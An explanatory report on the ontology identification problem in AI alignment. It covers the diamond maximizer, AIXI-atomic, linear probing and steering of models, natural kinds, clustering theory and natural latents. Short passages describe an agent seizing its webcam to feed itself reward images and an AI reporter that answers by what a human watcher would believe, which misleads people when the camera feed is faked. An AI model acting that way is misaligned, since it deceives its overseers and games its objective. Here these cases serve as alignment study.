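# Do AI models learn categories that human values can attach to?

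## What is the ontology identification problem?

The ontology identification problem is how to make an AI system's goal refer to the intended things when the system's own categories are unknown or change over time. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of categories and relations that an agent, model or database uses to describe the world. In the usual example, programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build an agent to make diamond. The agent's world model has carbon atoms among its basic objects, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, which is the structure of diamond. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic object of the type "carbon", so the quantity in the goal is now zero or undefined, whatever the agent does.

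Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because physics defines it precisely, while nobody has a precise definition of harm or fairness. He also gave the agent as much computing power as it could use. If the agent's goal still fails to pick out diamond under those conditions, vague values and limited computing power can't be the cause. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already described a similar problem, using an agent that has to keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

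The fullest statement of the problem is *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI alignment. It separates two difficulties. When the substrate is unknown, nobody knows what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon nucleus has six protons and a proton has quarks, but there may be something below quarks. When the representation is unknown, the programmers know exactly what diamond is but can't tell which part of the agent's model represents it. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, compares these to an unknown territory and an unknown map. Its example of the unknown map resembles what interpretability researchers now do. A programmer shows the system graphite and diamond through a webcam, notes which parts of the model respond, and thinks they have found the "carbon" concept. Then the system reorganises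 its model to run more efficiently, and the finding no longer applies. This can happen without any new physics, so the tutorial predicts that designers will face the unknown map long before an agent discovers anything about quarks.

### The agent restricted to atomic physics

Arbital uses AIXI to explain why the programmers can't just tell a powerful agent to make diamonds. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI as a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could generate its future sensory inputs and rewards from its actions. It gives simpler programs more weight, shifts weight toward those that predict well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

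If the goal is changed from "reward" to "number of diamonds", the programmers need a way to count the diamonds each program represents. They know what a program's output means, because it predicts the bits coming from the webcam, but nothing else inside the program has a fixed meaning. One program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation in an unknown format. Another, in Arbital's more extravagant example, might simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out what the next bits will be. No general procedure extracts a count of diamonds from an arbitrary program, so the goal can only be a function of the inputs. But an agent whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds can seize the webcam and feed itself pictures. De Blanc also considers defining the goal over inputs, since the set of possible sensory inputs stays fixed when the ontology changes, but rejects this for a similar reason, because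 the builders care about the environment and the signal is only a proxy for it.

A natural fix is to allow only hypotheses that represent diamond in a known way. Arbital calls the result AIXI-atomic. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, represented in the same format, and the goal is based on the number of carbon atoms (objects of type 6) bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

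If this agent ran in the real universe, which is quantum-mechanical, none of its hypotheses would fit directly. It would still have to account for its data, including the results of quantum experiments. The simplest atomic universe that accounts for them probably contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then choose actions to increase the amount of diamond in the universe *around* that imaginary computer. Arbital doesn't predict what this would look like from outside, but there is no reason to expect it to produce diamonds.

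Letting the agent consider quantum universes as well does not help if its goal stays the same. The expected value of an action a is the sum, over hypotheses h, of P(h) × U(h, a), where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis and U(h, a) is the amount of diamond in the universe it describes after the action. If the goal returns zero for every quantum universe, because there are no type-6 objects there to count, those terms are the same for all actions and do not affect the choice between them. The agent can therefore be almost certain that it lives in a quantum universe and still choose its actions based entirely on the unlikely hypotheses that it does not.

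The programmers wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and to keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding but has no formula for it. De Blanc proposed a rule for very small models, one of several ways to carry a goal from an old ontology to a new one. There may not be a single answer. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, argues that the name covers problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

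### Ontologies that nobody wrote

One commenter on the Arbital article objected that the difficulty comes entirely from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define, the commenter argued, that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach everyone already agrees won't work for real systems. The commenter did accept that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

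One part of the objection still applies. Nobody writes the ontology of a current language model by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model accurately predicts human text, and often images, and whatever categories it has are a by-product. Anyone who works with these models therefore now faces the problem of an unknown representation. The unknown substrate seems less pressing, because the training text already explains carbon at every level from jewellery to quarks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the deep physical mismatch a useful mental picture but say they don't think it very likely.

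A model's fluent use of a word such as "diamond" is weak evidence about the category that drives its predictions, so researchers look inside the model instead of asking it. Christiano and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the camera will show. Its designers train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the system's own representation of the vault into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers until somebody takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image, at which point only the first reporter answers correctly.

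They find activations there. A neural network processes its input in successive steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. For example, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied a network that other researchers had trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black or white discs and flip their opponent's. The training data included no description of the board. The network has 8 layers and computes 512 numbers at each.

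To see whether the network tracks one anyway, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations and predicts labels that people supply. For each square, a linear probe computes a separate weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. The weights for a label define a direction in activation space along which the concept is more or less present. With the labels *black*, *white* and *empty*, linear probes were right about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the most likely colour. With the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, relative to the player about to move, probes on the best layer were right 99.6% of the time.

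So the researchers who first looked for black and white were using the wrong ontology. Translating between the two vocabularies is easy (on odd-numbered moves, "mine" means black), but a linear probe can't do it on its own. The result also held up in a harder test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the mine/yours probe with a baseline that is given the whole board as it would stand if no disc ever flipped, and the probe still closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

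Models do not represent every concept as a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list exceptions in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and relations such as company to chief executive, for which one study found no linear representation when the company and executive rarely appear together in text. They argue that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

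The word "ontology" also has an older use in computer science, which will matter when this report discusses matching systems of categories. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an ontology in this sense as a formal representation of a domain of knowledge. It is usually a file in a standard language such as OWL that lists classes, properties and relations. A person wrote the file, and anyone can open it and look up "diamond". An agent's world model is an ontology in de Blanc's sense, and if the agent learned it, there may be no such list to consult.

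### When a value attaches to a category

For a human value to get a grip on a learned model, four things have to hold of the relevant category:

- It is present: the model's activations carry the distinction.
- It is locatable: some procedure finds where and how they carry it.
- It agrees with human judgement on new cases, including cases unlike those used to find it.
- It can guide what the model does.

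The Othello network does well on all four, though the category is much simpler than any value. Testing the last one took a separate experiment, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Using a technique called steering, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network ran, for instance to push one square from "yours" toward "mine". They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors per position fell from about 2.7 without the push to 0.10 with it.

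Research on grammatical number in a small language model shows that one of these conditions can hold while others fail. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for a singular/plural direction in Google's Gemma-2B. In their training data, 95% of the singular subjects appeared in short phrases ("The grandfather") and 95% of the plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. An ordinary linear probe scored 92.5% on new data with the same skew, but 51.2%, about chance, when they removed the correlation and 9.2% when they reversed it. The probe had mostly found the direction for sentence structure. Steering along that direction also failed. Even on data with the original skew, the verb form that matched the subject remained almost three times as likely as the opposite one.

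The activations did contain the distinction between singular and plural. Using the same activations, a method that looks for what the two kinds of phrase have in common reached 82.0% on the balanced data. But none of the directions tested in Gemma-2B made the opposite verb form the more likely one, although some did in two other models. Singular and plural are among the least disputed categories in language, and the training data was deliberately given a severe skew, so these results are little evidence of how often this happens. They do show that a method can score highly on familiar data even when it has found something other than the intended category.

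A model can also encode a category that doesn't reliably guide its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical cases to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Given one hazardous case and one benign one, a probe on the model's activations ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. But the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. The most successful steering attempt got the model to flag 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but made it miss 4 it had caught.

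I would not fully trust the 98.2% as a measure of "hazard", for the reason Gemma-2B illustrates. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only where a case came from would rank about 83% of pairs correctly. The gap between the probe and the answers is probably real, but part of it may exist because the probe detects writing style rather than hazard.

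### Two expectations

People disagree about how hard this problem will be. Optimists think the world has regularities that any good learner will pick up, and that human words mostly name them. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to human groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, that formed concepts for the same stable regularities. It argues that good concepts are easy to align across minds, sometimes with only a one-line dictionary entry. Arbital suggests that if designers restrict an agent to hypotheses in a language they can read, its best model of the world may already contain diamond as a natural category, and the designers would then only have to find the right entry. In a LessWrong discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, one commenter was similarly optimistic because people in ordinary conversation come to understand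 the boundaries of each other's concepts after very few examples.

Christiano and his co-authors allow that language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to decipher. They worry more that a model's concepts could differ from human ones so messily that nobody could describe them as higher-level or lower-level versions of human concepts, or as abstractions at all. They see no reason why training a network should produce the same knowledge as human science, and in the worst case the best predictive model has no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". A system might predict how a society will develop from principles that don't refer to any individual's preferences or beliefs. They also think models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

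In a milder form of the pessimistic expectation, the human categories survive but don't fit together. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, describe how the relations among named concepts can become impossible to reconcile within the existing ontology when a model relies on a concept that people have not named. They detected this in current language and vision models, and found that adding the missing concept to an interpretable model brought human and machine reasoning closer together.

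## What makes a category natural, and can clustering find it?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real structure in the world and supports inference to new cases. Gold is a standard example, because someone who learns that a sample is gold can predict its melting point, density and reaction with acids. Someone who learns that an item is "footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, can predict hardly anything beyond its price. If "person" or "harm" resembles gold, a model that only learns to predict its data may learn the category without anyone pointing it out. If it is more like footwear under $100, the model needs some special reason to learn it.

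There are 15 ways to group four objects and 115,975 ways to group ten. Clustering algorithms take unlabeled objects and return one of these groupings, so they are the most direct attempt to get categories from data alone.

### Grue and similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that data alone don't favour one grouping over another. In the encyclopedia's version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before the year 2050, or if it is blue and someone observes it after that. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue. Each one supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", but the first claim implies that an emerald dug up in 2051 will be blue, and the second implies that it will be green.

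Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before 2050 and green if observed later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which means grue if observed before 2050 and bleen if observed later. A preference for simple hypotheses, like the one built into AIXI, has the same problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the strange hypothesis would be the shorter one in a language with "grue" among its basic words.

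Goodman thought we prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" for a long time and predicted well with it, so the word is entrenched and "grue" is not. In 1969, W. V. Quine thought the preference came from similarity, because two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), he regarded kind and similarity as "substantially one notion".

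But similarity is no easier to define. Suppose a is more like b than like c when a and b share more properties than a and c do. If every set of objects counts as a property, then every pair of objects is equally similar, because any two of n objects are together in exactly 2^(n−2) sets. Four objects, for example, form 16 sets, counting the empty one, and any two of the objects are together in 4 of them. The definition works only if some properties already count for more than others.

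Quine thought that people and animals are born seeing some things as more alike than others. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he observes that a response rewarded for a red circle will carry over to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some innate sense of similarity, he argued, nobody could learn a habit. He thought natural selection had made this sense roughly fit the world. The fit is imperfect. For example, colour strikes people as a deep resemblance, but scientists have found that it mostly isn't. Quine expected each science to replace the general notion of similarity with a more specific one. Zoologists, for instance, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor.

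*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short file written from the viewpoint of AI, proposes that some philosophical problems "must be solved for successful AI" but that defining similarity in general is a problem to evade. Designers of neural networks arguably did evade it, since they never define similarity in general. Each network still has a spacing of qualities, which comes from its inputs, architecture and training.

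### What a predictive learner would pick up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six marks that philosophers have suggested for a natural kind. For example, members should share properties, and observing some members should support inductive inferences about others. Some philosophers add that one kind should never shade gradually into another. Chlorine can't shade into argon, because chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom has a number in between. Others add that kinds should nest, as species do within genera. The main accounts of natural kinds differ over which of these marks to keep. Philosophers developed these accounts with science in mind rather than machine learning, but each has consequences for a learner whose only task is to predict its data.

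Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that a kind has an essence, often a hidden one. For Kripke, something that looks just like gold but lacks atomic number 79 is not gold. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H2O, and argued that the word "water" on Earth has never referred to XYZ. On this account, the programmers in the diamond example made a reasonable request, because "carbon" had referred to the same thing all along.

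A predictive learner will find an essence only if something in its data depends on that essence. A learner trained on how liquids look and taste will put H2O and XYZ in one category, while one trained on laboratory records will separate them. Essences are also rarer than textbook examples suggest. Ordinary water is a shifting mixture that includes OH⁻ and H3O⁺ ions, and biologists have not found traits shared by every member of a species and by nothing else.

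Richard Boyd developed his account of kinds with species in mind. He describes a kind as a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For example, few people are taller than 2.5 metres, because children inherit their parents' build and extreme height usually comes with serious illness. No single property is necessary for membership, and the edges of the kind can be vague. Boyd also applied the idea to moral goodness.

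A predictive learner has the best prospects of finding natural categories on this account, because it can use some of a cluster's properties to predict the others. But it will also use properties that occur together only in its training data, as the singular/plural probe did. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, offers an alternative to Boyd's account that requires only that the cluster be stable, whatever the cause. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, defends Boyd's appeal to a mechanism, arguing that what goes wrong in the body explains why a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment go together. The mechanism matters when training a model because it gives a reason to expect the cluster to hold on new data.

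In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2015) keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but drops the requirement of a mechanism that holds the cluster of properties in balance, since gold has no such mechanism. He defines a kind as a highly connected node in a network of causes, where a few core properties produce many others. Gold's core properties are atomic number 79 and one of a few mass numbers. In large aggregates of atoms, these produce its colour, its melting point of 1337 K and its density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. He contrasts gold with dirt, which may be sand, oil or soot, and about which one can say little except that it is unwanted where it is.

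Khalidi also explains why prediction alone can miss the core. Someone who knows a metal's exact colour, lustre and malleability can infer its melting point, although none of these causes the melting point, because all four are effects of the same core. A learner could therefore predict very well with a category made entirely of effects. But that category could lead it to infer the wrong melting point for gold-plated tungsten, which has gold's colour and almost exactly its density but melts at a far higher temperature. If Khalidi is right, a learner needs data in which the usual effects do not all occur together, or the results of experiments, before it has much reason to represent the core.

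Pluralists think there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things. John Dupré's example is the lily. Florists count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists exclude both from the genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers both classifications real and neither privileged. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that philosophers should study each kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it, including ethical and political ones. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2019), in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, complain that most theories of kinds don't match how successful sciences classify. Ludwig (2023) reports that a growing number of philosophers would give up the term "natural kind".

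If kinds depend on aims, a predictive learner will find the kinds that help it predict its particular data. A language model's data is text, so it should learn the florist's category of lilies as well as the botanist's. It should also learn categories that have no members. The philosopher Ian Hacking compares child abuse with satanic ritual abuse. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and investigators found real instances of it. Allegations of satanic ritual abuse led to an extensive British inquiry in the 1990s, which substantiated none of them. People wrote a great deal about both. A model needs both categories to predict this writing, so we can't tell from their usefulness for prediction which of them has members.

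### How clustering works

The k-means algorithm divides points into k groups, where the user chooses k. It starts with k centres, often placed at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each step either lowers the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres or leaves it the same.

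The points A = (0,0), B = (1,0), C = (0,3) and D = (1,3) are the corners of a rectangle three times as tall as it is wide. If k is 2 and the centres start at A and C, then B joins A and D joins C. The centres move to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3), and the next round changes nothing. Each point is 0.5 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The algorithm has split the points by their second coordinate.

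We now multiply the first coordinate by ten. If it was a length in centimetres, this just converts it to millimetres. The points become (0,0), (10,0), (0,3) and (10,3), and the best split is now by the first coordinate, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other. The table gives the objective value for every kind of two-way split.

| Split | Original | First coordinate × 10 | Both coordinates given equal spread |
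| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By second coordinate (AB, CD) | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| By first coordinate (AC, BD) | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| By diagonals (AD, BC) | 10 | 109 | 8 |
| One point against three | 6.7 | 72.7 | 5.3 |

Statisticians often deal with arbitrary units by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate the same spread. In this example, that turns the rectangle into a square, so the two sensible splits tie. The data contain both groupings, and which one the algorithm returns depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance.

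The result also depends on where the centres start. If they start at (0, 1.5) and (1, 1.5) with the original points, A is 1.5 from one centre and about 1.8 from the other. The same holds for each of the other points, so no point changes cluster and the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 9. Users therefore usually run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest total.

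Hierarchical clustering doesn't require users to choose the number of groups, k, in advance. The usual version begins with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left, which gives a tree of groups within groups. Users can cut the tree at any level. A tree built from photographs of pets might separate cats from dogs near the top and individual breeds further down.

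The versions of this method differ in how they measure the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of points, one from each group, while complete linkage uses the farthest pair. On the original four points, single linkage merges A with B and C with D at a distance of 1, then joins the two pairs at a distance of 3. After the change of units, it merges A with C and B with D at 3, then joins those pairs at 10. Building the tree doesn't require choosing k, but the result still depends on the metric. The method always produces nested groups, so a nested result is not evidence that the kinds in the data are nested.

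### Kleinberg's theorem

Suppose somebody does settle the metric. There is still the question of which clustering method to use, and Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what any good method ought to do. He treated a method as a function that takes the table of distances between points and returns a partition, meaning a division of the points into groups that don't overlap. He proposed three axioms:

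- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- Richness: every partition is possible, in the sense that some table of distances would produce it.
- Consistency: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the partition doesn't change.

Scale invariance doesn't help with the four points because it only covers changing the units of all the measurements together, which keeps the ratios between distances fixed. Changing the units of just one coordinate alters those ratios.

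Kleinberg proved that no function satisfies all three axioms. If one did, then by richness some table of distances, d1, would make it put every point in its own group, and another table, d2, would make it return a different partition. We can multiply every distance in d2 by a number large enough that each is at least as big as the matching distance in d1. By scale invariance, the function would still return the partition it gave for d2. But we can also get this enlarged table by starting from d1 and increasing distances. Under d1 every point is in its own group, so all of those distances are between groups, and by consistency the function would still have to put every point in its own group. It would therefore have to return two different partitions for the same table, which is impossible.

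Single linkage can satisfy any two of the axioms, depending on its stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it violates richness. If it stops when the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart, it violates scale invariance, because the result depends on the units. If it stops when the nearest groups are further apart than some fraction of the largest distance in the data, such as a tenth, it violates consistency. Moving one group far away increases the largest distance and so raises the threshold, and two other groups that had been separate may then merge.

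Most attempts to escape the theorem weaken consistency, which is a stronger requirement than it seems. A clustering function might treat a loose set of points as one group. If the left and right halves then each contract into a tight ball, most people would see two groups, but consistency requires the function to still return one.

Keeping only half of the axiom doesn't remove the impossibility. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) mentions proofs that it survives whether the method has to tolerate only growing distances between groups or only shrinking distances within them. The short proof already covers the first case, because it never shrinks a distance. A mirror image of that proof covers the second case by starting from a table of distances for which the method puts all the points in one group, then only shrinking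 distances.

More careful changes do work. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, require the same partition only if the "right" number of groups has stayed the same. They define that number as the k for which the best objective value improves most over the best with k−1 groups. Single linkage then satisfies all the axioms. So does k-means on easy data, where every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own and the largest group is at most one and a half times the size of the smallest. Strazzeri (2018), in *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, replaces consistency with a different condition and describes an algorithm that satisfies it and the other two axioms.

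Results appear to conflict on whether clustering can satisfy the original axioms when the data are easy to cluster. Cohen-Addad and his co-authors prove that k-means can violate the original consistency axiom on very well-separated data. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) presents a version of k-means that satisfies all three axioms when the data are clusterable. The two results use different definitions of well-separated data, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that the gaps it requires are very large.

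The most informative way to avoid the impossibility result is to return a tree of clusters. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) adapt the axioms so that a partition only has to appear somewhere in the tree. The loose group that turns into two tight balls is then no problem, because the tree can contain both the large group and the two small ones inside it. They also require that relabelling the points makes no difference. Single linkage meets these requirements if it merges all tied groups at once, but complete, average and Ward linkage do not.

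But Kuroda and colleagues prove that infinitely many other methods also qualify, and that for many pairs of them, no single tree could contain all the groups that the two methods find. Even methods that don't conflict may differ in how many groups they find. In an example with five items and one table of distances, four qualifying methods find three, two, one and zero groups, counting only groups larger than a single item and smaller than the whole set.

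The methods on any finite list of qualifying methods will all return the same groups if the groups are separated enough. No fixed degree of separation is enough for every possible method, because one can always define a stricter method. So whether the choice of clustering method matters depends on how well separated the kinds are. It matters less for chemical elements, which have nothing between chlorine and argon, than for categories with many borderline members, such as those named by most everyday evaluative words.

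### Watson, Sterkenburg and Mollema

In 2023 the philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg debated in *Philosophy & Technology* whether clustering identifies natural kinds. Watson had claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very similar. On his pragmatic view of kinds, a coarse clustering into species and a fine one into breeds can both be right, as answers to different questions. He did not define natural kinds as whatever ideal clustering would find, because some of them may be impossible to compute.

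Sterkenburg replied that the algorithm gets credit for choices people make before it runs. Somebody has to decide what counts as one object, what to measure, and how to compare the measurements, and the algorithm can return natural groups only if those choices are natural. He added that clustering has no clear criterion of success comparable to the correct labels used to check a supervised classifier. Kleinberg's theorem suggests that even a good distance metric doesn't determine which clustering method is good.

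Watson (2023) answered both points in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*. According to Mollema (2024), *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Watson agreed that it would be absurd to say that *all* clustering algorithms find natural kinds. But he counted the choice of metric as part of the algorithm, because supervised learning depends on similar choices and nobody concludes from this that supervised learning achieves nothing. As for success, he pointed out that researchers can test clusters for stability, for example by clustering many random subsamples, and for generalisation to new data.

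In the four-point example, a different metric gives different kinds, even if the metric counts as part of the algorithm. Stability doesn't settle which split is natural, because the split by the second coordinate survives small changes to the points, and after the change of units so does the split by the first. Generalisation is a better test, provided it involves properties that the clustering did not use. If A and B turned out to share a third property that C and D lack, that would favour the original split, just as gold's melting point favours grouping metals by atomic number over grouping them by price. Quine's and Khalidi's accounts would also support this test.

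Mollema disagrees with both Sterkenburg and Watson. He thinks Sterkenburg asks too much, because a method without ideal mathematical properties can still help scientists approach natural kinds, and which kinds exist is an empirical question. He argues against Watson that everyday human categories mostly aren't natural kinds. For example, people use "water" for many fluids that contain a lot besides H2O. He concludes that clustering may well describe how people form categories, but that we should then drop the word "natural" and say only that clustering identifies kinds.

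HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* proposes a more modest claim, that some algorithms construct clusters and someone else has to decide whether these are natural kinds. That fits what happens in practice. But deciding is the hard part, and it isn't obvious who would do it for a large neural network.

### Distances that a network has learned

Sterkenburg's objection is easiest to make when a person picks the measurements. Researchers can instead cluster a trained network's activations, where training determined which inputs lie close together. One could see this as a machine version of Quine's answer. Natural selection shaped the human sense of similarity by trial and error, and training adjusts a network by penalising bad predictions. A learned distance has therefore already passed a weak form of the generalisation test, because the network that produced it predicts well.

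This doesn't fully answer him, for two reasons. The first is that a network's predictions don't determine the distances between its activations. Suppose the four points are the activations of two neurons for four inputs, and the next layer computes 9 times the first activation plus the second. Its results for A, B, C and D are 0, 9, 3 and 12. If we rewrite the network so that the first neuron's activation is ten times larger and the next layer multiplies it by 0.9 instead of 9, the results are the same, and so is everything the network does afterwards. But k-means on the activations pairs A with B before the rewriting and A with C after it. Many networks have normalisation steps that restrict this kind of rewriting, and training may favour some versions over others, but the same problem can arise whenever the next step can compensate for the change.

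One way around this is to measure distance by the activations' effect on the next layer. In the example, the results 0, 3, 9 and 12 put A with C and B with D in both versions of the network. This ties the category to the network's behaviour, which is one of the conditions for attaching a value to the category. If the next layer had added the two numbers instead, the results would have been 0, 1, 3 and 4, and A would have gone with B. The grouping therefore depends on how the next layer uses these two neurons, which depends on what the network learned to predict.

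So Sterkenburg's question becomes one about the training data and task. In the Othello network, for example, training favoured the categories "mine" and "yours" because legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Clustering photographs of the board by colour would have found "black" and "white", which are also valid categories for Othello.

This may be less of a problem for human values than for natural kinds. A category that someone wants to attach a value to has to agree with human judgement, but it need not match a division in nature. A model that learns from human text learns from people who classified things with their own aims in mind, including ethical ones, and on Brigandt's view we should look to such aims to find kinds anyway. But the text reflects the aims of only the people who wrote it, and it also contains their confusions, such as the category of satanic ritual abuse.

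Franklin-Hall (2015) proposes in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* that natural kinds are the categories that would serve our own aims and those of a wide range of other agents. This makes naturalness a matter of degree. To test how much a network's categories depend on its particular training data, we could apply this idea by training many networks on different data and tasks and checking which categories recur. A category that nearly all of them share would be less likely to reflect one network's training set, and so a better candidate for something in the world.

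## Must different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Prediction alone does not require different learners to share any categories. Quine argued in 1975 that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. One could train many networks to check which categories recur in practice.

For example, two forecasters could predict the same coin's flips using different models. One believes the coin has a fixed bias, meaning a constant probability of landing heads, and starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The other pictures an urn with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip, she imagines drawing a ball at random and putting it back with a new ball of the same kind. After h heads in n flips, both forecasters give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 3/4 after two heads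 in a row, so no series of flips can favour one model over the other. But the urn model has no hidden constant, only counts that change with every flip, so it isn't obvious what a goal attached to "the bias" would refer to in it.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when this kind of translation must succeed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the connection between the two parts with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity (such as the coin's bias) that a model uses to explain its observations. Alice wants to be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers.

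The answer depends on two properties:

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent once we know the latent, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). Anything X1 reveals about X2 goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X2 alone. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is the usual example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable chunk gives us the temperature of all the others. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk gives us practically no more information about the molecules in a distant chunk.

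The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Given Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But they are also always equal. If either could still vary, they would sometimes differ, so each value of Λ allows only one value of R.

A natural latent therefore gives Alice her guarantee, because her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. The guarantee requires redundancy. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2, and he could use X2 for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to follow from Bob's whatever he picks, it has to follow from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is what redundancy means. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same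 information.

Real cases are only approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about a value, so a fair coin flip has 1 bit and a value we already know has 0. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority side in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

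Most of that error comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03. For the 6% or so of coins nearest to fair, the majority side is almost 50/50, with an entropy of about 1 bit, so these coins contribute about 0.06 bits to the error. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits about the majority side. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose.

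The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, and "mostly heads" leaves that out. By my calculation, the two batches still share nearly 3 bits of information after we know the majority. The bias mediates much better, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. After 1,000 flips, the contents of the urn determine the bias to within a few percentage points, so the second forecaster already had something very close to "bias" in her model.

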